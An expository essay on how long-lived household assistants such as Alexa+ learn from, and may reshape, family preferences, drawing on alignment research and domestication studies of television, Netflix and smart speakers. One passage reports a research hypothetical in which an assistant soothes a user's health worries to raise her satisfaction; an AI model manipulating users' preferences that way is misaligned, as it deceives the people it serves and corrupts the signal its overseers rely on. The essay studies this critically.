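# How long-lived household AI assistants reshape the preferences they are meant to serve

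## Household assistants and the signals they learn from

A household assistant is an AI system that the people in one home share. It remembers them and acts for them over months or years, playing music, keeping the shopping list, adjusting the heating and, increasingly, buying things. To be useful, it needs some idea of what they want, which it infers from their requests, corrections and purchases, and from the many occasions when nobody objects.

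The family also adapts to the assistant, as people learn which requests work, hand over certain chores and build the device into their evenings. Sociologists call this domestication, because the household fits the technology into its spaces, routines and values and changes in turn. After a year or two, the assistant is learning from habits it helped form, but developers still treat those habits as evidence of what people want.

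### From the smart speaker to the household assistant

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with a microphone that waits for a wake word, such as "Alexa", and carries out a spoken command. The original version of Amazon's Alexa mostly handled single commands, such as playing a song or giving the weather, according to Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026). *Challenges and Opportunities for the Design of Smart Speakers* (2023) reported that many users gave the same few commands every day, such as a request for a workout playlist. Such a device needs accurate speech recognition but very little knowledge of its owner.

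Its successor, Alexa+, needs much more. Amazon announced it in February 2025 and opened it to all US customers a year later. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, now handle the conversation, including Amazon's own Nova models and models from the AI company Anthropic (Amazon, 2026). The assistant can draw on what a customer has bought, watched and listened to, and customers can add facts of their own. In an example from Amazon (2025), one parent loves pizza, the daughter is vegetarian and the other parent eats no gluten, and Alexa+ can use these facts to suggest a recipe or restaurant for dinner.

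That example also shows how many people one assistant may have to serve. An Amazon executive, Moz Thomas, told Modern Retail that Alexa is "built for the whole household, not just one person". The assistant can tell people apart by voice and, on devices with a camera, by sight. In examples from Amazon's feature list, a parent asks Alexa+ to remind Dan about the dog when it next sees him, and a child's profile blocks voice purchases.

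Alexa+ can also speak without being asked. It may suggest leaving early when traffic is heavy, or mention that a gift somebody wanted is on sale. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, describes a sensor system that lets Alexa+ learn a home's patterns so that it can, for example, start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person.

Alexa+ can fill a grocery basket, order a takeaway through Grubhub or Uber Eats, and complete a purchase when the price drops. *Amazon's new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos* (Gerut, 2025) reports a talk by Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business. Panay said that if a household orders groceries often enough, Alexa can "just order ahead of time for you", and he described shopping as central to how the product will make money. Amazon therefore interprets the family's wishes and also gains when the family buys, so a purchase may not prove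 what the family wanted.

### A family and its dinners

An invented family of two parents, a teenager and a six-year-old will serve as an example. Late each afternoon, their assistant suggests a dinner. The parents said when they set it up that they wanted to cook every night, but by default it first suggests delivery from a nearby restaurant, and one "yes" orders the meal. To cook, somebody has to turn the suggestion down, think of a dish and check the fridge.

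The default is assumed for this example and does not describe any particular product. A developer might choose it innocently, because the assistant can complete a delivery order but can only give advice on a home-made curry. On most evenings one parent answers for all four, though the teenager sometimes answers first. The six-year-old has strong views about pasta but cannot place an order, so those views reach the assistant only if an adult passes them on.

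### Alignment, reward and the preference signal

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act according to people's preferences, broadly understood. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines its goal in nearly those terms. Developers need something that a computer can optimise, so they turn preferences into a reward, a number that scores what the system has done. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour by the system more likely.

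The most prominent method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it, developers first collect people's stated preferences, typically judgements about which of two responses is better. They use these to fit a reward model, a second program that estimates how people would score a response. They then train the AI system to earn high scores from the reward model, using those scores in place of people's own judgements.

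Families rarely supply judgements of this sort, so a wider term, "preference signal", is more useful for the home. It means anything a developer or assistant treats as evidence of what people want, including requests, ratings, corrections, purchases and continued use. People give some of these signals deliberately. According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, customers can say "Alexa, I have feedback" or click a thumbs-down icon, and the company keeps the transcript to improve its services. Amazon also trains its machine learning models on ordinary interactions and may use customers' shopping activity on Alexa to improve its product search.

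Researchers call this second kind of evidence implicit feedback because people give it without meaning to. *A scalable framework for learning from implicit user feedback* (2020) describes it as easier to gather at scale than explicit ratings and no extra burden on the user, but noisy.

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2019) details one method an Alexa team used to learn from such noise. The team divided three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions, with no more than 45 seconds between one utterance and the next. They marked a session as a failure if the user interrupted with something like "stop", or gave up after Alexa could not handle the request. They counted every other session as a success. The system then looked for rephrasings that tended to lead to success. If enough people followed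 "play maj and dragons" with "play imagine dragons", Alexa would make the substitution itself the next time, without asking. In live tests, this cut the rate of faulty responses to such requests by more than 30%.

The rule is sensible for misheard band names, because someone who gets the wrong song usually objects within seconds. But if a developer applied it to the family's dinners, a delivery that drew no complaint would count as a success, even if both parents regretted it by the weekend. The Alexa system predates the move to large language models, but developers can be tempted to count silence as approval whatever the technology. Chatbot researchers have tried even rougher measures. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) considers signals including whether the person replied and how long the reply was, and describes them as coarse proxies for the quality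 of the chatbot's messages.

### What people say, choose and endorse

Part of the difficulty is that "preference" has several meanings. A stated preference is what a person says they want, like the parents' plan to cook every night. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's choices, using the standard assumption in economics that people choose what they prefer. If the parents say yes to delivery on a wet Tuesday, delivery is their revealed preference for that evening. A reflective preference, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call an informed preference, is what a person would endorse after thinking it over with good information. A parent who looks back on a month of takeaways may be glad of the free evenings or sorry that the teenager still cannot make an omelette, and the order history would be the same in both cases.

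An assistant's log holds a great many choices and hardly any reflection, so developers lean on revealed preference. They know that people choose imperfectly, and the most common way to allow for this is a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that a person picks option c, and E[U(c)] is the value the person can expect from it. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the choice is random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best option. Developers observe the person's choices and use the formula to infer which values U would best explain them.

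This accounts for random slips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also depart from their best option in systematic ways, for example because of how somebody frames the choice. The family's default is one such frame. If the assistant always offers delivery first and the parents can accept with one word, they may choose it more often than they actually prefer it, and a developer who relies on the formula alone will mistake the convenience of saying yes for a preference for takeaway food.

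### The assumption of fixed preferences

The formula also has no time variable, so U stays constant. Alignment researchers usually assume that preferences stay fixed while the system learns them. Carroll and colleagues observe that existing techniques model what people want with a single, static reward function. They call this assumption unrealistic because preferences change, and the AI system may be one of the causes.

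Developers still have good reasons to assume that preferences are fixed. Fixed preferences are far easier to learn, and over a short period the assumption is roughly true. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept it for brief interactions that developers can separate from their wider social setting. They also consider reward learning adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can readily weigh quality against cost. Ordering one dinner is such a task, but choosing a household's dinners over several years as a child grows up is not.

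Preferences change for many reasons over that sort of period. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several: people adapt to what is available, discover what they enjoy, reconsider what matters to them, or deliberately acquire a taste, for example by taking up an art form to appreciate it better. Most of these changes are ordinary and many are welcome. A system that held family members to the preferences they stated on the first day would serve them badly.

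Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should respect her earlier wish or her present one. In a further version, the assistant has soothed Alice's worries about her health along the way, because that led to higher satisfaction, and she ends up truly content with her fast food, an outcome that would have horrified her earlier self.

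The invented family could reach a similar point without any soothing. Suppose it cooks through the spring and mostly orders in by autumn. A developer who fits one fixed U to the whole year will get a blend of the two seasons, which may suit the family in neither. Using only recent weeks keeps the user model, the assistant's picture of what the household wants, up to date, but doesn't show why the family changed. The parents may have discovered that they dislike cooking, or they may have got used to accepting the assistant's first suggestion. In the second case the signal may be corrupt, in the sense that it reflects a want the assistant produced in a way they would not endorse.

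### What the usage figures show

The importance of these questions depends partly on how many homes have such a system. On 28 October 2026, Amazon (2026) stated that hundreds of millions of customers were using "the new Alexa experiences" and were talking to Alexa two to three times more, but it gave no baseline or method. The phrase is loose and may include people who use Alexa only in Amazon's shopping app. Retail Dive (2026) reported that more than 350 million shoppers had used the app's Alexa for Shopping assistant in the year to the summer. The number of homes with a shared assistant in the full sense could be much smaller. Even so, Amazon counts over 600 million Alexa devices worldwide, and Thomas had already said in March 2026 that tens of millions of Prime members were using Alexa+.

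Amazon presents rising use as a sign of success. In January 2026, it reported twice the conversations, three times the purchases and five times the recipe requests. In July, Amazon (2026) told device makers that customers who upgrade increase their smart home engagement by nearly 50% in the first month and set up twice as many Routines, which are automations such as turning on the coffee machine at seven. Thomas argued to Modern Retail that people drop a new gadget once the novelty fades unless it does something for them, and said that weekly interactions with Alexa+ had kept growing.

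The argument has some force, because people do abandon useless gadgets and curiosity alone can't easily explain growth after the first weeks. But Thomas was speaking about a month after the general US release, which is early to declare the novelty over. The number of conversations also depends on how the device works. According to Amazon's privacy page, joining Alexa+ switches on Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue without repeating the wake word, and a device that makes it easier to keep talking will record more talk. Some of that talk is users retrying requests. *An Efficient Self-Learning Framework For Interactive Spoken Dialog Systems* (2024) found that users repeated or rephrased themselves in about 15% of the voice assistant interactions it analysed. The study predates the US release of Alexa+, whose rate may well be lower, but a total count doesn't distinguish new requests from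 repeated ones.

In August 2026, when Amazon began automatically moving all compatible US Fire TV devices to Alexa+, it said that customers were picking Alexa's top recommendation over 40% more than with the original version. The company credits smarter recommendations, which may be right, but people may also have stopped looking further down the list. *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+* (Rijo, 2026) carried the caption "Alexa+ narrows Fire TV choices". Amazon did not say how often people took the top result before, so the size of the change is also unclear. Amazon said in the August announcement that Fire TV customers were holding nearly twice as many conversations as before, but on another page (Amazon, 2026) that they were talking to Alexa more than 2.5 times as often. The two figures may count different things or different customers.

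Spending is even harder to interpret. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 40% more per order than those who do not, according to Retail Dive. These customers chose whether to use the assistant, and those planning a large order have more reason to consult it, so the gap could exist even if the assistant had no effect on what anyone spent.

The invented family would push several of these totals up. Before the family had an assistant, the parent cooked from memory and left no record. Now the parent discusses dinner with a device every afternoon and often orders it through the device, which adds conversations and purchases to the totals whether or not the family eats better or enjoys its evenings more. The fivefold rise in recipe requests suggests that many real households use Alexa+ to cook, so assistants in general may not pull people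 towards takeaways. But Amazon has not published how many of those recipes were cooked.

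## How families made televisions and phones part of home life

Usage totals don't show how a household came to use a device the way it does. Researchers studied this by interviewing people at home about their televisions, video recorders and telephones. Much of this work began in Britain in the 1980s, and its central idea, domestication, is named after the taming of wild animals. Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, traces the idea to several sources. Media scholars had theorised about audiences for years but had done little research on actual viewers and listeners. Researchers who studied consumption were asking what people's possessions mean to them. Meanwhile, home computers and video games had begun to compete with broadcasts for the television screen.

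Roger Silverstone, a British media scholar, brought these interests together in a project at Brunel University in the late 1980s. In *Families, technologies and consumption* and related papers, Silverstone, Morley and colleagues (1989) examined topics such as how media organise a home's time and space, and how men and women come to treat the same machine differently. *Consuming Technologies* (Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley, 1992) added a single framework for how households take in such technologies, which the earlier papers had lacked.

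### The moral economy of the household

The framework treats a home as a "moral economy". Its members earn and spend in the ordinary economy, but they judge what they bring home by values that come from the family's history, beliefs and internal politics. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley borrow the anthropologists Jonathan Parry and Maurice Bloch's argument that the meaning of money changes when it passes from the market into the home, where longer-term obligations matter more. For example, a wage earned by the hour may become a holiday fund that nobody is allowed to touch.

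Televisions, phones and computers are harder to make part of home life than other household objects because they are both objects and media, which researchers call double articulation. A family chooses a television partly as a piece of furniture, then has to decide which programmes to allow and who may watch them. With a telephone, families argue about the bill and worry about unwelcome callers.

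This is why the researchers rejected the idea that technology simply has effects on passive users. If each home decides by its own values what a thing is for, the same computer can be a games machine in one house and a homework tool next door. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley go further and say that, as often as not, the family changes the computer much more than the computer changes the family's routines. Their chapter is mainly theoretical and gives no count to support this claim, so the claim is best read as an informed judgement. They also think that money and social position limit what a family can make of its purchases.

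The families in this research could change what a computer meant to them, but their use did not alter the machine. A household assistant itself changes with use, so the family's idea of what it is for becomes part of what it learns.

### Four processes in the home

Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley divide domestication into four overlapping processes, called appropriation, objectification, incorporation and conversion. Some of the best illustrations come from an earlier study, which Morley (1992) describes in *Television, Audiences and Cultural Studies*. In the spring of 1985, he interviewed 18 families in one area of south London. Each had two adults, at least two dependent children and a video recorder. All were white, most were working class or lower middle class, and many had lived in the area all their lives. Morley recorded the interviews, which lasted one to two hours, speaking to the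 parents first and usually bringing in the children later.

Appropriation covers the discussions and decisions through which a household acquires something. Morley suggests that many parents bought a home computer as a modern set of encyclopaedias and a sign that their children belonged to the future. A good number of these computers ended up back in their boxes under the stairs because the families didn't know how to use them. This is Morley's interpretation of a familiar pattern, not a finding from the 18 families. If he is right, a manufacturer who took those sales as demand for computing would have been mistaken, because many parents were buying out of hope for their children.

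Objectification means placing an object in the home, both physically and symbolically. In the London families that had a remote control, it typically sat on the arm of the father's chair. One daughter said her father kept two, one on each side.

Incorporation means fitting the technology into the household's timetable. One woman told Morley that she got up at about six on Sunday mornings, while everyone else was asleep, to watch what her husband had recorded for her. The timetable can also keep a device switched off. *Análisis de la domesticación y estudio sobre el uso* (Haddon, 2016) describes a study by Sun Sun Lim of middle-class Chinese households in small flats, where some parents gave up television while a child did homework in the living room. A viewing record from such a home would show little viewing during homework, but it would be poor evidence that the parents disliked television.

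Conversion is the use of a technology, or talk about it, to present oneself to people outside the home. Several of the London women discussed *Dallas* and *Dynasty* with colleagues, and one said that she and the women she worked with had little else in common. Another found that she was cut off from the usual conversation on her housing estate because her tastes differed from those of most women there. Most of the men said they never talked about television, except for sport. Some viewers therefore valued a programme partly because they could talk about it the next day.

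Later researchers stressed that this process is ongoing. Haddon and Silverstone went on to study single parents, people who worked from home and people around retirement age to see how a change in circumstances altered people's relationship to the technology they already owned. After retiring, for example, a couple may want their telephone for quite different purposes.

### Who chose the programme

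None of the women in Morley's study used the remote control regularly, and several complained that their husbands changed the channel while they were watching. Most relied on a husband or child to work the video recorder. The men tended to plan the evening's viewing from the newspaper and watch in silence, while the women talked, knitted or ironed in front of the set. Many of the women felt that just sitting and watching would be a waste of time.

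Morley attributes these differences to people's roles. Home was a place of leisure for the men but a place of work for the women, even if they also had a job elsewhere. Families in which the man was unemployed and his wife worked lend this some support, because those men were somewhat more likely to record their own programmes for later and let the others watch what they wanted. But there can only have been a few such families among the 18, so this is weak evidence.

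A 1982 American study by James Lull, which Morley summarises, found a similar pattern. Fathers most often controlled the choice of programme, according to both the researchers' observations and other family members. Lull also noted that people often watch what somebody else has chosen, which researchers call enforced viewing. A log of the family set would therefore reflect the father's choices more faithfully than the mother's, even if she was in the room throughout. The invented family with the dinner assistant has the same problem, since one parent usually answers for all four.

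Even a person who picks up the remote may not want the programme. Morley cites the German researcher Hermann Bausinger, who described a husband who came home in a rage, hardly spoke and switched on the television. Bausinger took this to mean that the husband wanted to see and hear nothing. In another of Bausinger's examples, a mother sat through a sports review that bored her to be near her eldest son. In 1979, Elliott Medrich described American homes where the television was always on as background noise. Viewing hours would have been a bad guide to what any of these people liked.

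Morley relied on interviews and did not observe people watching. Some of the men seemed anxious to prove that they were in charge, though having the family in the room helped, because wives and husbands often interrupted with sarcastic corrections. Surveys also found more overlap between men's and women's viewing than his interviews did. He argues that surveys count any viewing, while his interviewees described what they watched with attention and enjoyment. That may explain much of the gap, but he accepts that men may have been reluctant to admit watching fiction.

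Joke Hermes, another media scholar, also objected that Morley reduced everyday life to power relations and overlooked the routines that help explain how people use media. Morley conceded that he had drifted from studying families as units to comparing men with women, and that the children's views had become marginal, partly because the younger ones got bored. He also offered a second reading of the remote control, in which the father clings to it because his authority is fragile. Both readings fit the interviews, and in both the mother rarely gets to choose.

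### The telephone and the wider world

The telephone posed a different problem for families because people outside the home could interrupt home life. Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley describe teenagers using the phone to build a circle of friends and an identity, while mothers took responsibility for keeping in touch with relatives. Families made rules about incoming and outgoing calls.

Those rules were for a telephone that stayed in the house. A mobile call reaches people wherever they are, so being out is no longer much of an excuse for not answering, and friends or employers may come to expect a reply at any hour. A household can't easily change that expectation by itself. According to Haddon, the spread of portable devices, especially the mobile phone, led domestication researchers to pay more attention to people's social networks outside the home.

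Children often don't pay for their own phones. Haddon notes that this gives parents a say, on top of their long-standing worries about children and technology. He and Jane Vincent contributed to a study of children's smartphones and tablets in nine European countries. The study used interviews and focus groups with children, parents, teachers and youth workers. A companion survey measured how many children had the devices and what they did with them.

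Domestication researchers also warn against exaggerating how much a new device changes people. They generally expect new habits to build on old ones. Haddon describes work by Katie Ward, who found that households' online activities grew out of interests they already had. If the same holds for household assistants, much of what an assistant learns in its first months will be about the family as it was before the assistant arrived, and the assistant's own influence will show up later, if at all.

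### How household use fed back into products

Silverstone saw domestication as a spiral in which what people do with a product influences what companies make and sell next. Broadcasting is an early example. Morley argues in a chapter written with Silverstone that broadcasters built their schedules to match the routines of the home. Viewers then arranged their evenings around those schedules. For example, one London father's plan for *Dallas*, a serial called *Widows* and a film depended on how much videotape he had left.

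Morley writes that broadcasters based much of their scheduling on the traditional picture of a father who goes out to work, a mother who stays at home and their dependent children. By the time of his book, only 13.8% of British households fitted that description. Broadcasters were in effect using one user model for the whole country, and most households had to live with a timetable designed for a different kind of family.

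By the mid-1990s, the domestication research had attracted some commercial interest in Britain. Haddon and Silverstone studied why professional middle-class households took up or rejected cable television, and how people in five countries were using the early internet. Much of this work appeared only in reports and conference papers, and Haddon names no product that changed because of it. The general idea of a cycle between home use and design is plausible, but these studies did not follow any single device from the home back to its designers and out to homes again.

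The older cycle was also slow, because a company had to commission research, interpret it and bring out a new model or schedule. A streaming service can record what each customer watches and change what it offers them the next evening.

### Netflix and mutual domestication

Siles, Espinoza-Rojas and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Mutual Domestication of Users and Algorithmic Recommendations on Netflix* that users and Netflix domesticate each other. Users fit the recommendations into their daily lives, while Netflix uses the recommendations to turn them into ideal consumers of its service.

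Between January 2017 and February 2018, the researchers interviewed 25 people in Costa Rica, aged 20 to 53, who described themselves as heavy users of Netflix. They chose 20 from replies to a social media call and found the other five through interviewees. Most were well educated, and some worked in the communications industry. The interviews lasted 53 minutes on average. Each person opened their own Netflix account on a projected screen and talked through it while the researchers took screenshots, which they could check the answers against. The researchers identified five dynamics from the interviews.

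The first is personalization, building an individual relationship between the user and the service. People treated their profile as a reflection of themselves and guarded it. Lara, 26, was angry when her sister's soap operas changed her recommendations, and told her to get her own account and stop "polluting" the profile. Others tried shows they had doubts about on somebody else's account to keep their own clean, so Netflix's data partly reflected how people wanted to be profiled. The profiles also encouraged housemates to think of viewing as private, which would have been hard for the London families with one good television.

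Integration means weighing Netflix's recommendations against other advice, such as reviews and friends' opinions. Catalina, who ran an audiovisual production company, said she watched far more on other people's recommendation than on Netflix's, but Netflix estimated in 2012 that 75% of what people watched came from some sort of recommendation. Both could be right, because the company's phrase is broad, people may not notice every suggestion, and Netflix may have recommended a show to the friend who passed it on. Siles and colleagues observe that the person who receives a friend's tip usually can't tell whether it began that way.

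Rituals are when and where people regularly watch. Jimena, a freelance consultant, put on a show at lunch for company, even one she had seen "a thousand times". Every Saturday, Monica went through the genres one by one to find a film that she, her mother and her sister would all like. Netflix has said that it takes account of the device, the time of day and the day of the week, so it can adjust its recommendations to habits like these. It could learn precisely when Jimena has lunch and still wrongly infer that she watches because she loves the show, rather than for company.

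The fourth dynamic, resistance, consists mostly of complaints. Fernando, a gay rights activist, could not understand why Netflix never showed him its LGBTI category. Many people resented paying US prices for a catalogue almost 30% smaller. A few used software that made them appear to be in another country, which Netflix forbade and sometimes blocked. The only reason anyone gave for cancelling was a lack of money. Siles and colleagues conclude that resistance did not lead people to leave, but they had recruited heavy users, so anyone who had left in annoyance was unlikely to take part.

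Conversion means much the same as in the earlier scheme. María, a student, watched one series because she loved the friends who watched it and wanted something to talk about with them. Netflix tried to bring such conversations into the service, first with a feature called Friends and then, in 2013, with Netflix Social, which used Facebook. Neither did well, and the company fell back on fairly generic sharing tools. This is the study's clearest case of users changing the product, which they did by ignoring the features Netflix offered.

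The evidence for the other direction is weaker. Siles and colleagues had no access to Netflix's internal data and relied on its engineers' blog posts and its executives' public remarks. In one post, the company wrote that it wanted members to know how it was adapting to their tastes, because this builds trust and encourages feedback. The researchers infer that some of users' sense of control may come from the design. The post shows what Netflix was aiming for, but not how far the company succeeded with these 25 people.

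In a 2025 interview, the Institute of Network Cultures' *Living With Algorithms In Costa Rica*, Siles reported that people, particularly younger ones, had become much more aware that algorithms shape what they see. They worried about disinformation and the time they spent on the platforms, but their use kept growing. Siles takes this to suggest that people believe they can manage the risks. He has also met some who dislike how the platforms work but feel they have no choice. Both groups would add to usage totals in the same way, though only the first could be said to endorse what they were doing.

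### Causes and amounts

Interviews are good at uncovering what a device means to people, which a log can't record, but they are much worse at separating causes. Sofía, a 41-year-old professor in the Netflix study, was delighted that the service had offered her a category of shows about strong policewomen, and said it knew her "inside out". The category may have matched a taste she already had, strengthened a mild interest by putting more of these shows in front of her, or given her a name for a habit she had never thought of as a taste. Her account is compatible with all three explanations, and she may not know herself which is right.

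To separate them, a researcher would need to know what Sofía liked before she joined and what happened to the tastes of similar people who never joined. None of these studies had such a comparison group. Morley visited his families once, and Siles and colleagues describe a single round of interviews, so both studies relied on people's memories of what had changed. The samples, 18 stable white families from one part of London and 25 Netflix enthusiasts, can show that something happens but are too small and unusual to show how often it happens in the wider population.

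In a 1991 passage quoted by Somerville, Silverstone, Hirsch and Morley of the Brunel team called research with households an "intractable problematic activity" for which they had to devise their own methods. According to Haddon, the team started with participant observation, interviews and diaries of how people spent their time. They later added maps of the home drawn from memory, conversations about family albums, and analyses of the household budget. When several methods give the same result, the researcher depends less on any one person's account. Somerville took part in a Scottish study that interviewed household members together, which brought out conflicting views that a single spokesperson might have hidden.

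Better methods of this kind give a fuller picture of a family, but researchers still can't learn from them what the same family would have wanted without the device. Other researchers have also had little chance to re-examine the evidence. The original Brunel project produced 20 case studies of nuclear families, but Haddon writes that they were difficult to make available, and as a result many later commentators seem to know only the first study.

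## How families change their speech and habits around smart speakers

Smart speakers keep a record of what people say to them, so researchers don't have to rely only on what families remember. Garg and Sengupta (2020), in *He Is Just Like Me*, collected the Google Home histories of 18 American families. The histories contained 38,465 commands from 34 adults and 25 children, recorded between May 2017 and April 2019, and covered an average of 58 weeks per family. The researchers also interviewed parents and children separately, in case either held something back in front of the other.

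The record is incomplete because family members could leave out anything they wanted to keep private, and because the researchers discarded about one command in eight that had neither a transcript nor a recording. The device may have failed to catch some of these commands, in which case discarding them would make the families' early difficulties look smaller than they were.

Like most of the home studies so far, this one concerns the older, command-driven speakers, which remembered little or nothing of earlier conversations.

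### Learning to be understood

New owners often begin by playing. For the Montréal master's thesis *« O.K. Google, assiste-moi »*, Lachance (2019) interviewed 26 Google Home users, including six families. Christophe, a father, described a frenzy of questions that lasted about a week before he settled into regular use. Myriam said she and her partner spent their whole first evening making the device say silly things and turned to its intended uses only after running out of idiotic questions.

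Many of the serious requests failed. Johanne asked for Pink Floyd, pronounced the name as carefully as she could and got other music, so she switched the speaker off and used her phone. Myriam, a French speaker, estimated that the speaker got her English requests right about half the time. Michel spoke to the device as he would to a person, with "please" and "thank you", while his partner Carole had learned to say just "OK Google, temperature". Lachance explains that each extra word was one more the software could misinterpret.

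People who persisted changed the way they talked. Catherine, aged eight, said the device understood her father from the start but she had to practise. Her mother had to think about which verbs would turn on the living room light. In the American families, children learned to shorten their sentences, raise their voices and exaggerate certain sounds, and most needed a parent's help only for the first two or three months. When one ten-year-old asked for Justin Bieber, Google Home offered a radio mix for "Juxter". His father repeated the request with stretched vowels and the boy copied him.

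As a family gets better at this, the rate of failed commands should fall even if the software stays the same. A developer who saw only the totals could easily credit the software.

Four of the American children kept repeating or adjusting about 80% of their commands, on average, for as long as the record lasted. Parents in these families said that their children often spoke loudly to get the device to respond, and parents in two of the families had noticed the same aggressive tone when the children talked to friends and relatives. One mother said that her son would start shouting if she did not listen, because he thought that what worked on Google would work on her. He was five, and children that age also shout at their parents for other reasons, so her explanation may be only partly right.

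Lachance found that people who blamed themselves for a failed command tended to keep trying, while those who blamed the machine were more likely to wait for an update. Éric, another father, told his children to respect the machine and take the gum out of their mouths.

### Narrowed requests

As families learn which requests work, they stop making many of the others. In *Assumptions Checked*, Beneteau, Guan and colleagues (2020) placed Amazon's Echo Dot with 10 families for a month, recorded their exchanges with it and interviewed them before and after. None of the families had owned such a device before, as one of the researchers wrote in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let's Work on Your Communication Skills*. Over the month, they used it for a steadily narrower range of things. They learned what it could do by trial and error, by asking it, and from friends and relatives, and paid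 less attention to the manufacturer's emails.

The pattern lasts well beyond a month. Garg and Sengupta sorted commands from the families they studied into 29 categories and found that 13 of these accounted for 80% of the adults' commands. Almost everyone kept trying new kinds of commands, but the adults rarely made a habit of them.

An assistant that learns from requests can't learn from the ones people have given up making. Suppose the invented family asks its speaker for a curry recipe three times in the first week. The speaker first plays a song with "curry" in the title, then reads out a recipe that needs coconut milk but can't suggest a substitute, and finally says that it can't help. The parent finds a recipe on a phone and never asks the speaker for one again. Three months later, the log contains hundreds of requests for music and timers but no recent ones for recipes, so it looks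 the same as the log of a family that has no interest in cooking.

In narrowed requests like these, people ask only for what they have learned the assistant can do, so the log doesn't record their other wishes. A developer could still find the three failures in the first week's log. But the Alexa method that learned from rephrasings would have learned nothing from this parent, who did not rephrase. A developer who used only recent weeks of data would miss the failures altogether. The assistant might then suggest recipes less often, which would give the family even less reason to ask.

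In Lachance's interviews, Fanny tried the Google Home's timer, got tired of repeating herself and went back to her old kitchen timer, so she still wanted a timer. Amélie, who was 11, had never thought of checking her multiplication homework with the device. When her father brought this up during the interview, she said she might use it a little more now that she knew. In *Digital Ethnography of Home Use of Digital Personal Assistants*, Paay, Kjeldskov and colleagues (2020) analysed 3,542 online reviews and comments about three brands of speaker and identified the "invisible interface" as a particular problem. A voice device has no menu to browse, and people can't ask for a function they don't know about.

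A family can make fewer kinds of request without having more unmet wishes. Much of the early variety was play, and Christophe lost nothing when his week of questions ended. Jonathan, who used his Google Home to play music, suspected that it could do much more but saw no point in finding out, since his phone already did everything he needed. People may use a narrower range of commands because they are frustrated, don't know what else the speaker can do, or are content with what they have, and the log will look much the same in each case. A short conversation with the family would often reveal the reason.

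Horsley, Carver and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Families in the Digital Era*, a conference paper on smart technology in family homes, argue that companies often design voice devices around values that do not reflect families' everyday needs. They say the devices "satisfice" those needs, or meet them just well enough. A family in that position would make do with the speaker and keep using it, neither content nor frustrated.

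Failures can also make a usage log look better than it should, because they add interactions. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues, 2026) covers more than eight years of research on older people and voice assistants. In one study, seven people with mild cognitive impairment, each with a care partner, lived with a spoken medication reminder system for 20 weeks. About 38% of user interactions arose from misunderstandings. People asked why a reminder had come or explained that they had already taken the pill, but the system could not use what they said.

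The team's broader deployments, with 26 such pairs and 9,328 interactions, had the same problem. Some of the heaviest users were unhappy, and their totals were high because they kept retrying things that had not worked. Zubatiy and colleagues admit that they at first treated high interaction counts as success.

A device can also narrow what a family hears by repeating what it played before. *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface* (Mascheroni, 2024) followed 20 families in and around Milan, each with a child aged eight or under, through three rounds of interviews between November 2021 and January 2023. Nine of the families owned and used a smart speaker. In one home, four-year-old Tommaso asked Google for children's stories and got *Rapunzel*. His mother, Petra, said the device often chose that story because the family had often asked for it.

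Mascheroni cites this as an example of smart speakers reducing people's control over what they listen to. Petra may well be right about the cause, but the study relied on interviews, so it could not check how the software chose the story. *Rapunzel* is also popular enough to be chosen for other reasons. If she is right, each new playing would count as further evidence of a taste that the software was also reinforcing. Tommaso did like the story, though, so the family had little reason to object at the time.

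### Routines and connected devices

Commands that people keep using can become part of a daily routine. Tommaso took over asking for Milan's weather every morning, which his mother used to do. Brause and Blank (2020) interviewed 12 users in the summer of 2018 for *Externalized Domestication*. One of them, Adam, had said "good night house" every night for about a year. The command switched off lights, amplifiers and anything still streaming, and turned on the bedroom lights upstairs.

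Adam's routine depended on many devices working together. Brause and Blank argue that researchers can miss this if they look only at the four processes of domestication, so they propose a fifth, externalisation, in which networked devices influence each other's domestication. For example, a family whose speaker controls the lamps may choose new lamps because they work with the speaker, and may put the speaker where it can pick up commands about them. Andrew, another of the 12, had planned to buy one or two speakers but bought more so that he could walk between rooms without missing any of a podcast.

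Externalised domestication can extend to other people's homes. Peter bought an Echo Dot for a friend of about 89 who kept falling. He put it in the centre of her house and set it up so she could call him for help. Her speaker was therefore useful partly because of the devices in Peter's own home.

This makes habits harder to interpret as preferences. Stéphanie, in Montréal, used to turn on her lights by hand. After her household connected them to the Google Home, the wall switches had to stay on for the voice commands to work, and she gradually got used to speaking instead. Daniel, one of Brause and Blank's interviewees, had moved into a house where the first light switch was on the far side of a dark room, so telling Alexa to turn on the lights solved a problem he already had. Both would appear in a log as people who ask for light every evening, even though Stéphanie started asking because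 she could no longer use her switches.

The same conflict between voice commands and light switches ended differently in Milan, where one family gave up on automated lights because the mother kept pressing the switch. Another family kept the system, and the mother, Sara, said her husband got angry when she used the switches by accident. Whoever sets up the devices has more say over which habits the others have to learn.

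Brause and Blank recruited largely through online groups for smart speaker users, and seven of their 12 interviewees described themselves as technically proficient, so most homes probably have much simpler setups than the ones they describe. Mascheroni found that speakers generally supplemented books, YouTube and other media without replacing them. By the third round of the study, only Sara's family still used a speaker to control its lights day to day.

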